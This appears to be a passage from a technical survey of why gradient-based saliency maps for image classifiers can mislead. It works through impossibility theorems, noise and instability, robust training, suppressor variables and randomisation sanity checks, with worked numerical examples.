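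The argument shows that such pairs of networks are possible, but not that training often produces them. An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret suggests that the problem also arises in practice. They used gradient maps from several networks to choose the pixels least important to an ordinary network, then replaced those pixels with the image's average colour. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the maps came from networks with specially regularised gradients than when they came from the ordinary network itself. If another network's map predicts a network's behaviour better than its own map does, its own map reflects more than how it classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of individual scores to interpret a classifier. Where that is unavoidable, they recommend using networks trained with such regularisation.

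### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

Methods such as integrated gradients were meant to be more reliable than the plain gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what such methods can reveal in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

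Suppose someone wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves up or down by at most δ. There are two possibilities, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The person looks at the attribution scores and applies some rule to choose between them. Let r₀ be the rule's success rate on the network that is hardest for it among those where the first answer is correct, and let r₁ be the same for the second answer. The theorem states that

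r₀ + r₁ ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single pixel. Let its value be 1, let the baseline be 0, and compare two networks:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's actual value, so every complete method has to give the pixel a score of 1 in both networks. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises f₁ and lowers f₂. A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The function x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 at both ends, so the pixel gets a score of 0, yet the output falls if the pixel gets brighter. The plain gradient gives the right answer in all three cases, since it is 1 for f₁ and −1 for the other two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to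 a feature.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values in question, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The standard methods work perfectly for linear models, which cannot represent them.

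The theorem concerns what a user can learn from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and infer from this that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

The theorem also covers only questions about how the output responds when a feature changes, and even a correct account of the contributions may not answer those. It doesn't apply to plain gradient maps or occlusion maps, which aren't complete, but they have the separate weaknesses described earlier.

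### Does the theorem matter for trained networks?

A worst-case theorem does not establish that ordinary networks cause the same trouble, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they do. One is a calculation for simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction of change in the output between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

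The other is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the effect, or predict whether the effect would be substantial. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

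The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it may appear, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually look at regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment didn't test them.

Later work disagrees about what to conclude. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, read the theorem as a consequence of very general assumptions about the network. They show that if the network is smooth and nearly linear, any method that is complete, linear and gives zero to irrelevant features stays close to the gradient times the difference from the baseline, provided that its scores don't change abruptly when the network changes slightly. Their bound on the gap is

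L × d × M / 2,

where M measures how strongly the network curves, d is the number of inputs, and L limits how quickly the attributions can change with the network. For a linear network M is 0, so there is no gap. For a 224 × 224 colour image d is 150,528, and the sharp bends in a ReLU network make M very large, so the bound promises little for image classifiers. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive, and propose a framework that keeps only linearity from the usual axioms.

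Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the pessimistic result to the plain gradient in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if knowing it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. They measure that complexity by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. For a linear model, the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because a tiny change to the function around one point can produce any gradient there without changing the function elsewhere.

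Gradients become informative again if the model is known to have limited slopes and curvature, or if someone can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such a guarantee, explanations of single decisions are meaningless. That is too strong for networks in general, because training doesn't pick an arbitrary differentiable function. But it does mean that whoever presents a map has to explain why the network is simple enough for the map to be informative. Their paper covers tabular data and leaves images to future work.

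Other papers trace the errors to correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on networks that explain their own predictions, proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that some are linear combinations of others. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly collinear.

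### Getting more evidence than a single map

All these arguments apply to someone who has only the attributions. Researchers can get more evidence by changing the network, querying it directly, or knowing beforehand how it reaches its outputs.

Researchers can test a saliency method by keeping the image and the method fixed and changing the network, for instance by replacing its trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. This test can expose a faulty method, but a map that changes may still be wrong.

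Questioning the network directly means running it on altered inputs chosen to answer one specific question. Fong and Vedaldi did this when they covered the spoon and then the jar in the "chocolate sauce" photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs a simple version needs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5 per cent can move the output by at least 1 per cent. We try n random values and record whether the output moves. If the pixel has no effect, this never raises a false alarm. If it does have an effect, the chance of detecting it is

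1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L = 1 is the limit on the rate of change, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Five runs give a chance of 92 per cent. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together. For ten pixels, such as those in a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs. The approach is practical for checking a particular suspicion, such as whether a classifier responds to a hospital's mark on an X-ray, but not for mapping a whole image.

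The most direct way to separate the two causes is to build a network that follows a known rule. Kim and colleagues generate simple images of letters and boxes and label them by a fixed rule, such as "1 if both boxes are present". After training, they test the network on new images that differ in only one object to check that it follows the rule. If a map then highlights the letter, which doesn't affect the network's output, the method is at fault. However, the images are unrealistic, with white shapes on a black background at 64 × 64 pixels, so a method that correctly highlights the boxes may still fail on a photograph.

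## Why are gradient maps noisy and unstable?

Gradient maps from ordinary networks are usually speckled. In a map for a photograph of a gazelle, the animal may be somewhat brighter than its surroundings, but many isolated pixels elsewhere are bright too. There are two explanations, and under both of them backpropagation computes the derivatives correctly. One is that the method is at fault, because the derivative fluctuates between images that look identical and so its value for any one of them means little. The other is that the network really does depend on scattered pixels.

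### Averaging over noisy copies

*SmoothGrad* gives direct evidence of such fluctuations in a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers moved in small steps from a photograph to a very slightly noisy copy. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network correctly classified every image along the way. But the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

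Their remedy, which gave the paper its name, is to average the gradient maps of many noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise),

where M is the gradient map, n is the number of copies, and each copy gets fresh random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The researchers got the best-looking maps when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values in the image. Going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference.

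The two-input network from the earlier sections, whose gradient jumps where x₁ = x₂, shows what averaging does. With σ = 0.1, the averages over many copies are:

| Input | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| (1.99, 2) | (2, 1) | (4.36, −1.36) |
| (2.01, 2) | (7, −4) | (4.64, −1.64) |

The jump nearly disappears, but at (1.99, 2) SmoothGrad gives x₂ a negative value even though slightly increasing x₂ raises the score. The average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function, so it describes how the score responds across a neighbourhood rather than at the image itself. That may well be more useful to know. SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation, though, because the average is still zero if all the noisy copies lie where the function is flat.

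The evidence that the averaged maps are better is visual. In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They also thought SmoothGrad was better at separating two objects in the same picture. They had no correct maps to compare with, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging removes information about how the network decides. They add that the improvement could have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

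Adding noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A white pixel already has the highest possible value, so about half of its noisy copies exceed it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise to the map, and reports that they made up as much as 12.62 per cent of samples in one experiment.

### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues suggest why depth could make derivatives erratic. They built networks with random, untrained weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

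They also proved that in a plain network, the correlation between the derivatives at two typical inputs is

1/2ᴸ,

where L is the number of layers. The derivative is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path counts only if every ReLU on it is on. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are on for the first input, and only half of those are also on for the second. Each layer therefore halves the overlap between the two sums, and after ten layers the correlation is about one in a thousand.

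Residual networks, or ResNets, add the input of each block of layers to its output. With the usual normalisation, the correlation between their gradients at different inputs falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each block's contribution down to a tenth.

This shows that a derivative can look like noise before the network has learned anything, so speckles alone aren't evidence of poor features. The result is less informative about heatmaps of trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. The halving rule also applies to pairs of inputs that switch on largely different units, while two nearly identical photographs switch on mostly the same ones. Ordinary ResNets still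 produce noisy maps in the experiments below, although their maps should be much cleaner if shattering were the main cause of the speckles.

### Cleaner maps from robust networks

Another way to investigate the speckles is to keep the method and change how the network learns. Much of this work uses adversarial training, which protects networks against adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong label. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of

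max over small changes δ of error(x + δ),

so the network has to classify each image correctly even after the most damaging small change.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, using ResNets for the last two. They plotted the gradient of the training error rather than the class score, and processed the images only by clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features.

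They attribute the difference to what the two kinds of network learn, and illustrate it with a simple model in which one strong feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time and many weak features are barely related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the sign of the mean, and accuracy drops to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95 per cent.

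The first classifier's gradient map is faint, covers all 10,000 weak features and leaves out the strong one. The second classifier's map is a single bright spot. Both maps are faithful to their classifiers, so if real networks resemble this model, a speckled map correctly shows that the network relies on many patterns that people don't notice.

Comparing trained networks shows that the speckles depend on the network as well as the method. But adversarial training both discourages features that a tiny change can override and makes the error vary less around each training image. A smoother function has a steadier derivative even if the network uses the same features, so those who attribute the speckles to fluctuating derivatives would also expect cleaner maps. *SmoothGrad* reports that training on noisy images sharpens the maps, but this finding is ambiguous for the same reason.

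This evidence was also visual. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments exploratory, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks being closer to human vision rest mostly on pictures.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) replaced this visual judgement with a number in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measured the "alignment" between an image x and its gradient g:

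alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖.

In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For the image (3, 4), a gradient in the direction (1, 0) gives a distance of 3, and one in the direction (3, 4) gives 5, the largest possible distance. So an image is hardest to push across the boundary when the weights look most like it.

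To test whether this holds in deep networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet on ImageNet with a range of settings. They made the networks robust by penalising large gradients of the error, not by adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, but levelled off on the digits. For individual images, the two measures were closely related on the digits but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A robust network may have cleaner maps on average, but that doesn't justify trusting a particular map because it looks clean.

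They suspect that the penalty also made the ImageNet networks more linear, which would support the explanation based on smoothness. Alignment measures how closely a map resembles the image, not how faithful the map is. They point out that black pixels, which have a value of 0, add nothing to x · g, even when the map correctly marks a missing stroke there.

Making a network more robust doesn't always make its gradients more recognisable either. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with the direction of change that would make an image more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, with three methods of making networks robust, the similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined.

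Researchers now use robust gradients for more than heatmaps. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide images towards a chosen class, partly because the classifier's gradients are supposed to resist arbitrary manipulation. This expectation is reasonable for gradients of the error, but not for gradients of class scores. Adding the same function to every score, as in the previous section, can still change the score gradients arbitrarily without affecting the adversarial training error.

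### Marking where the digit might have been

A cleaner map isn't necessarily a better guide to the decision. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more for the prediction. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest derivatives or only those with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful whenever less than 40 per cent of the pixels remained, but for adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest derivatives were more useful.

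This test measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, but the original network may have used different information. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two stacked blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

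Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. But the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that an ordinary network's gradient map also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, and called this "feature leakage".

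They proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, which is easiest to follow with ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. The network

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

always gets the class right. If x₃ = 1, the whole score comes from x₃, but the derivative is 1 for each of the first five inputs. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way after ordinary training, giving equal weight to all five.

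This network isn't robust. An adversary who can lower each input by 0.35 reduces the score from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the class changes. One way to prevent this is to ignore small values by replacing each xᵢ in the sum with

ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35).

The score is now 0.65, and the same attack can lower it only to 0.3. The gradient is 1 for x₃ and 0 for every other input. When Shah and colleagues trained their network against changes of up to 0.35, its gradient also clearly picked out the one input that carried the signal.

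So robust training cleans up the map in this example because the new network doesn't respond to small changes elsewhere. The ordinary network does, and its gradient correctly shows this. Feature leakage is an error only if the reader takes sensitivity to mean contribution. The robust network's clean map isn't a corrected map of the ordinary network, since the two networks respond to different pixels.

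### A pixel that carries no information by itself

A map can also highlight an apparently irrelevant pixel when the method is correct and the network is the best possible one. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, while a second sensor records only the disturbance:

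x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. If s = 1 and d = 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and the output is 1.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −5 |
| Drop in output if set to 0 | 6 | −5 |
| Related to s by itself? | Yes | No |

All three attribution methods correctly show that the model needs x₂, but a weight on the second sensor doesn't mean that the signal is there. A surgeon who used the gradient to locate a brain function might therefore cut in the wrong place.

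The uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first because their noise is correlated. Together, the two inputs reach a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the model's weights, which show how to extract the signal, from its "activation pattern", which shows where the signal appears in the data. For a linear model with one output, the pattern is

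aᵢ = covariance(xᵢ, output) / variance(output).

If s and d are uncorrelated, this correction gives (1, 0) in the first example, so only the first sensor stands out. Brain researchers use the same correction. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields before comparing regions.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the argument to heatmaps in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. A linear model is the simplest neural network, and its gradient is its weights, which depend heavily on the disturbance. If the second sensor records only a tenth of the disturbance, so that x₂ = 0.1d, the best model is x₁ − 10x₂, and the uninformative input has ten times the gradient of the informative one. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the same weights for a linear model. Layer-wise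 relevance propagation multiplies them by the input, which leaves the disturbance in the map.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed two methods that estimate the signal's direction from data for every unit in a network. In VGG16, an image classifier, these learned directions captured more information about the units' outputs than the weights did. This suggests that cancelling disturbances is a large part of what deep networks do. Such cancelling would explain some of the speckles, since neighbouring pixels share disturbances such as lighting, and subtracting one pixel from another to remove a shared disturbance gives the two pixels derivatives with opposite signs.

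Noise that is independent across pixels doesn't have this effect. No pixel carries information about the noise in another, so the network can only average the noise out, not subtract it.

### Is it a false positive?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues turned the example into a general criticism in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). They call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, and list lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs. They propose that a method should give an input a nonzero score only if that input is statistically associated with the label. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley values all fail this test. They argue that an expert therefore can't reject a model just because the map highlights an input unrelated to the label, since the model may be using that input to remove noise from another.

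They also question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. A stronger heartbeat would raise x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so the output of x₁ − x₂ wouldn't change. But if the second sensor failed and returned 0, the output would jump from 1 to 6. An engineer who needs to know what could break the model should see x₂ on the map, but the corrected pattern (1, 0) would hide it. A researcher looking for the source of the signal would want the corrected pattern.

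*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the search for a correction beyond linear models. A model can use a feature that is unrelated to the target. Highlighting that feature is a false positive for a researcher asking which features relate to the target, but not for an engineer asking which features the model uses.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the effect in causal terms. The signal and the disturbance both influence x₁, which makes x₁ a "collider". By itself, x₂ carries no information about the signal, but once we know that x₁ is 6 and x₂ is 5, we can infer that the signal is 1. We can't identify this structure from the trained weights alone, because the same weights, 1 and −1, would suit two independent inputs that each carry information about the label equally well. To tell which case applies, we need to know how the data arose, and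 neither the network nor its gradient provides that information.

### Small changes to the image

Noise is visible in a single map, whereas instability is how much the map changes between similar images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changing an image too slightly to notice can greatly alter its map without changing the predicted label. They chose these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. In *SmoothGrad*, however, the derivatives fluctuated under random noise.

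Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the curvature of the network's function in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. With one input, a small change δ has these approximate effects:

change in output ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

change in slope ≈ curvature × δ

If the slope is 1, the curvature is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, the output rises by only 0.06, but the slope goes from 1 to 11. Such a change can easily leave the prediction the same while greatly altering the gradient map. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its curvature is zero except at the bends between them. Many bends close together act much like high curvature, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing them makes the maps more stable.

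Gradient maps of two indistinguishable images can differ greatly even when each map correctly describes the slope at its own image. This instability is a serious problem for anyone who reads a map as the reason for the prediction, because the network is unlikely to give both images the same label for entirely different reasons. A stable map can also be unfaithful. For example, an edge detector gives nearly the same picture for both images without using the network.

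### Adding a constant to every pixel

Some maps change even when nothing about the decision changes. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, considers two networks whose inputs differ by a constant shift. Such shifts are common, since one program may store pixel values from 0 to 255 while another subtracts the average first. A network can compensate for the shift by adjusting the constant terms in its first layer.

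The network S = 2x₁ + x₂ gives a score of 4 at (1, 2). If we add 10 to every input, the equivalent network is S′ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 30, which also gives 4 at (11, 12).

| | First network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (22, 12) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (22, 12) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

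The plain gradient is the same for both networks, but integrated gradients and gradient times input, two methods meant to improve on it, give different answers for the same decision. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues treat this as a failure of reliability. Integrated gradients gives different answers because its baseline is kept at zero. If black is zero in the first network, it is 10 in the second, and changing the second network's baseline to 10 restores the original scores. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, because zero is built into the method.

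### Stability across training and methods

In their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. The stability they studied is whether a network's map for an image stays the same as training continues. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They then took 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, and compared each network's maps from the two stages.

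They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. The overlap between the bright areas before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means identical areas, was:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Only the top two networks change places between the two methods, and ResNet50V2 comes last with both, so the rankings are not fully reversed, although Elangovan and Ting describe them that way. The results still support their recommendation to check claims of stability with more than one method, since someone who used only LayerCAM would have picked a different network as the most stable.

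A low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, however. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the network can reach the same correct diagnosis from different parts of the X-ray, and a faithful map should then change too. Comparing only correct predictions ensures that the diagnosis is the same, but the evidence behind it may still have changed.

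## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones shows whether a map depends on what the network has learned. If the map for a husky still highlights the snow afterwards, that highlighting can't be evidence that the network learned a shortcut. Samek and colleagues had already written that a random classifier gives random heatmaps, and these experiments test that claim for each method.

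Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that trained and random networks often produced similar maps. Later that year, they expanded this workshop paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers have called the experiments sanity checks since.

### Random weights and random labels

One of the two tests replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues ran it mainly on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five guesses include the right class 93.9 per cent of the time. Starting at the output, they randomised one block of layers after another until, after 17 stages, no trained weights were left. At each stage they made the map again and compared it with the original. They also tried randomising a single layer while the rest stayed trained,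 and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

The other test keeps the training procedure the same but shuffles the labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled as a 7. A large enough network can still memorise the training set, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images it did no better than chance. If a map reflects how images relate to their labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

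They compared maps using rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. To check these measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all the results were close to 0.

### Which maps changed?

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomisation moved down the network, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or completely random.

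According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad also passed, although its map for a bird ended up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. With gradient times input, the bird's outline remained visible throughout. Integrated gradients behaved similarly in that the maps still looked alike, but positive and negative scores had swapped places all over the image.

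Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. Their own maps do change at that point, but they still found almost no change when only the later layers, which turn features into a decision, were random.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all methods that leave the backward pass unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomized. Occlusion should pass almost automatically because, as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out, such methods use only the network's outputs, so ruining the outputs also ruins the map. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a map is reliable, since occlusion maps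 can still mislead in all the ways described earlier.

### An outline that comes from the image

The integrated gradients result led to a dispute about what counts as a change. With a black baseline, the method multiplies an average gradient by the image itself, much as gradient times input does. Four pixels are enough to show the effect:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
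| Pixel value | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 9 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, random | −18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients are unrelated, but if the map shows only absolute values, both products highlight the first two pixels and leave the others dark, because the first two are the bright ones in the image.

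Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, the workshop paper, argued that this effect had produced the high correlations. (Both had helped to invent integrated gradients.) Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline they score zero whatever the network does. Once the signs are gone, these pixels tie for last place in both rankings. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is

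3p / (3p + (1 − p)²),

which is 0.98 for p = 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. They got almost the same value, 0.42, by multiplying a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers and correlating the results. With the signs kept and all pixels included, the correlation fell to 0.

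So the scores from integrated gradients do depend on the trained weights. The criticism still applies to the pictures people look at, because a visible outline of the digit isn't evidence that the network uses the digit. Adebayo and colleagues' later paper reports correlations with and without signs, and Sundararajan and Taly say they haven't shown the method to be trustworthy.

A linear model shows the difference between the methods most simply. If the output is w · x, the gradient is w, so with random weights the gradient map is pure noise. Integrated gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), where x′ is the baseline, so its map is a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half this value. The derivative is w everywhere along the line from the baseline, so its average is w, not w/2. Halving every score wouldn't change how the map looks, but the scores would add up to only half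 of the change in the output.

### Why an untrained filter finds edges

Random weights don't always produce random maps, even without multiplying by the image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

S = sum over all positions of ReLU(filter output).

A pixel away from the border lies under the filter at nine positions. At each of them, the pixel affects S only if the ReLU there is on, and then its effect is the filter weight that falls on it. The derivative is therefore

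∂S/∂x = sum of the weights on x at those of the nine positions where the ReLU is on.

The pixel values affect this sum only by determining which ReLUs are on. With nine ReLUs, the derivative can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values.

In an evenly lit region, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so all the ReLUs are on or all are off, and every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some ReLUs switch on or off, which changes the derivative. In an example with a single row of pixels, the filter multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2, and the value at each end of the row repeats beyond it.

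| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Derivative | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The derivative is 1 on both flat stretches, although one is five times as bright as the other, and changes only around the edge. Nobody trained this filter to find edges. It also misses some edges. If the row rises from 1 to 5 instead, every ReLU stays on and the gradient is the same everywhere.

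This derivation covers a single layer whose outputs all have equal weight. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen when layers are stacked. In deeper networks, random weights in the later layers give the ReLUs' contributions random signs, which can hide the edges in noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals during the backward pass, which makes a large difference.

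### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple random network, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The network has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores.

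Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with the values (2, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two give a positive output, so only their ReLUs are on. If both have a weight of 1 for the class, the backward pass adds them and gives (2, 0), which is the patch itself. A filter is on only if it points roughly the same way as the patch, and when we add many such filters, the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel.

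About half of the active filters have negative weights for the class, and the plain gradient includes them. If the weights in the example are 1 and −1, the result is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which marks the dark pixel. Over many filters, the positive and negative contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights. This leaves a different random half of the active filters for each class, but any large random half adds up to nearly the same picture.

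The proof assumes that all weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, that there are many filters, and that all patches have about the same overall intensity. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Small filters are important. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 random filters reproduced a photograph of a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

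The theory also explains why the deconvnet needs max-pooling. Without it, the deconvnet ignores which filters are active, so the random filters cancel out. Max-pooling usually selects the active filters, and the deconvnet then behaves much like guided backpropagation.

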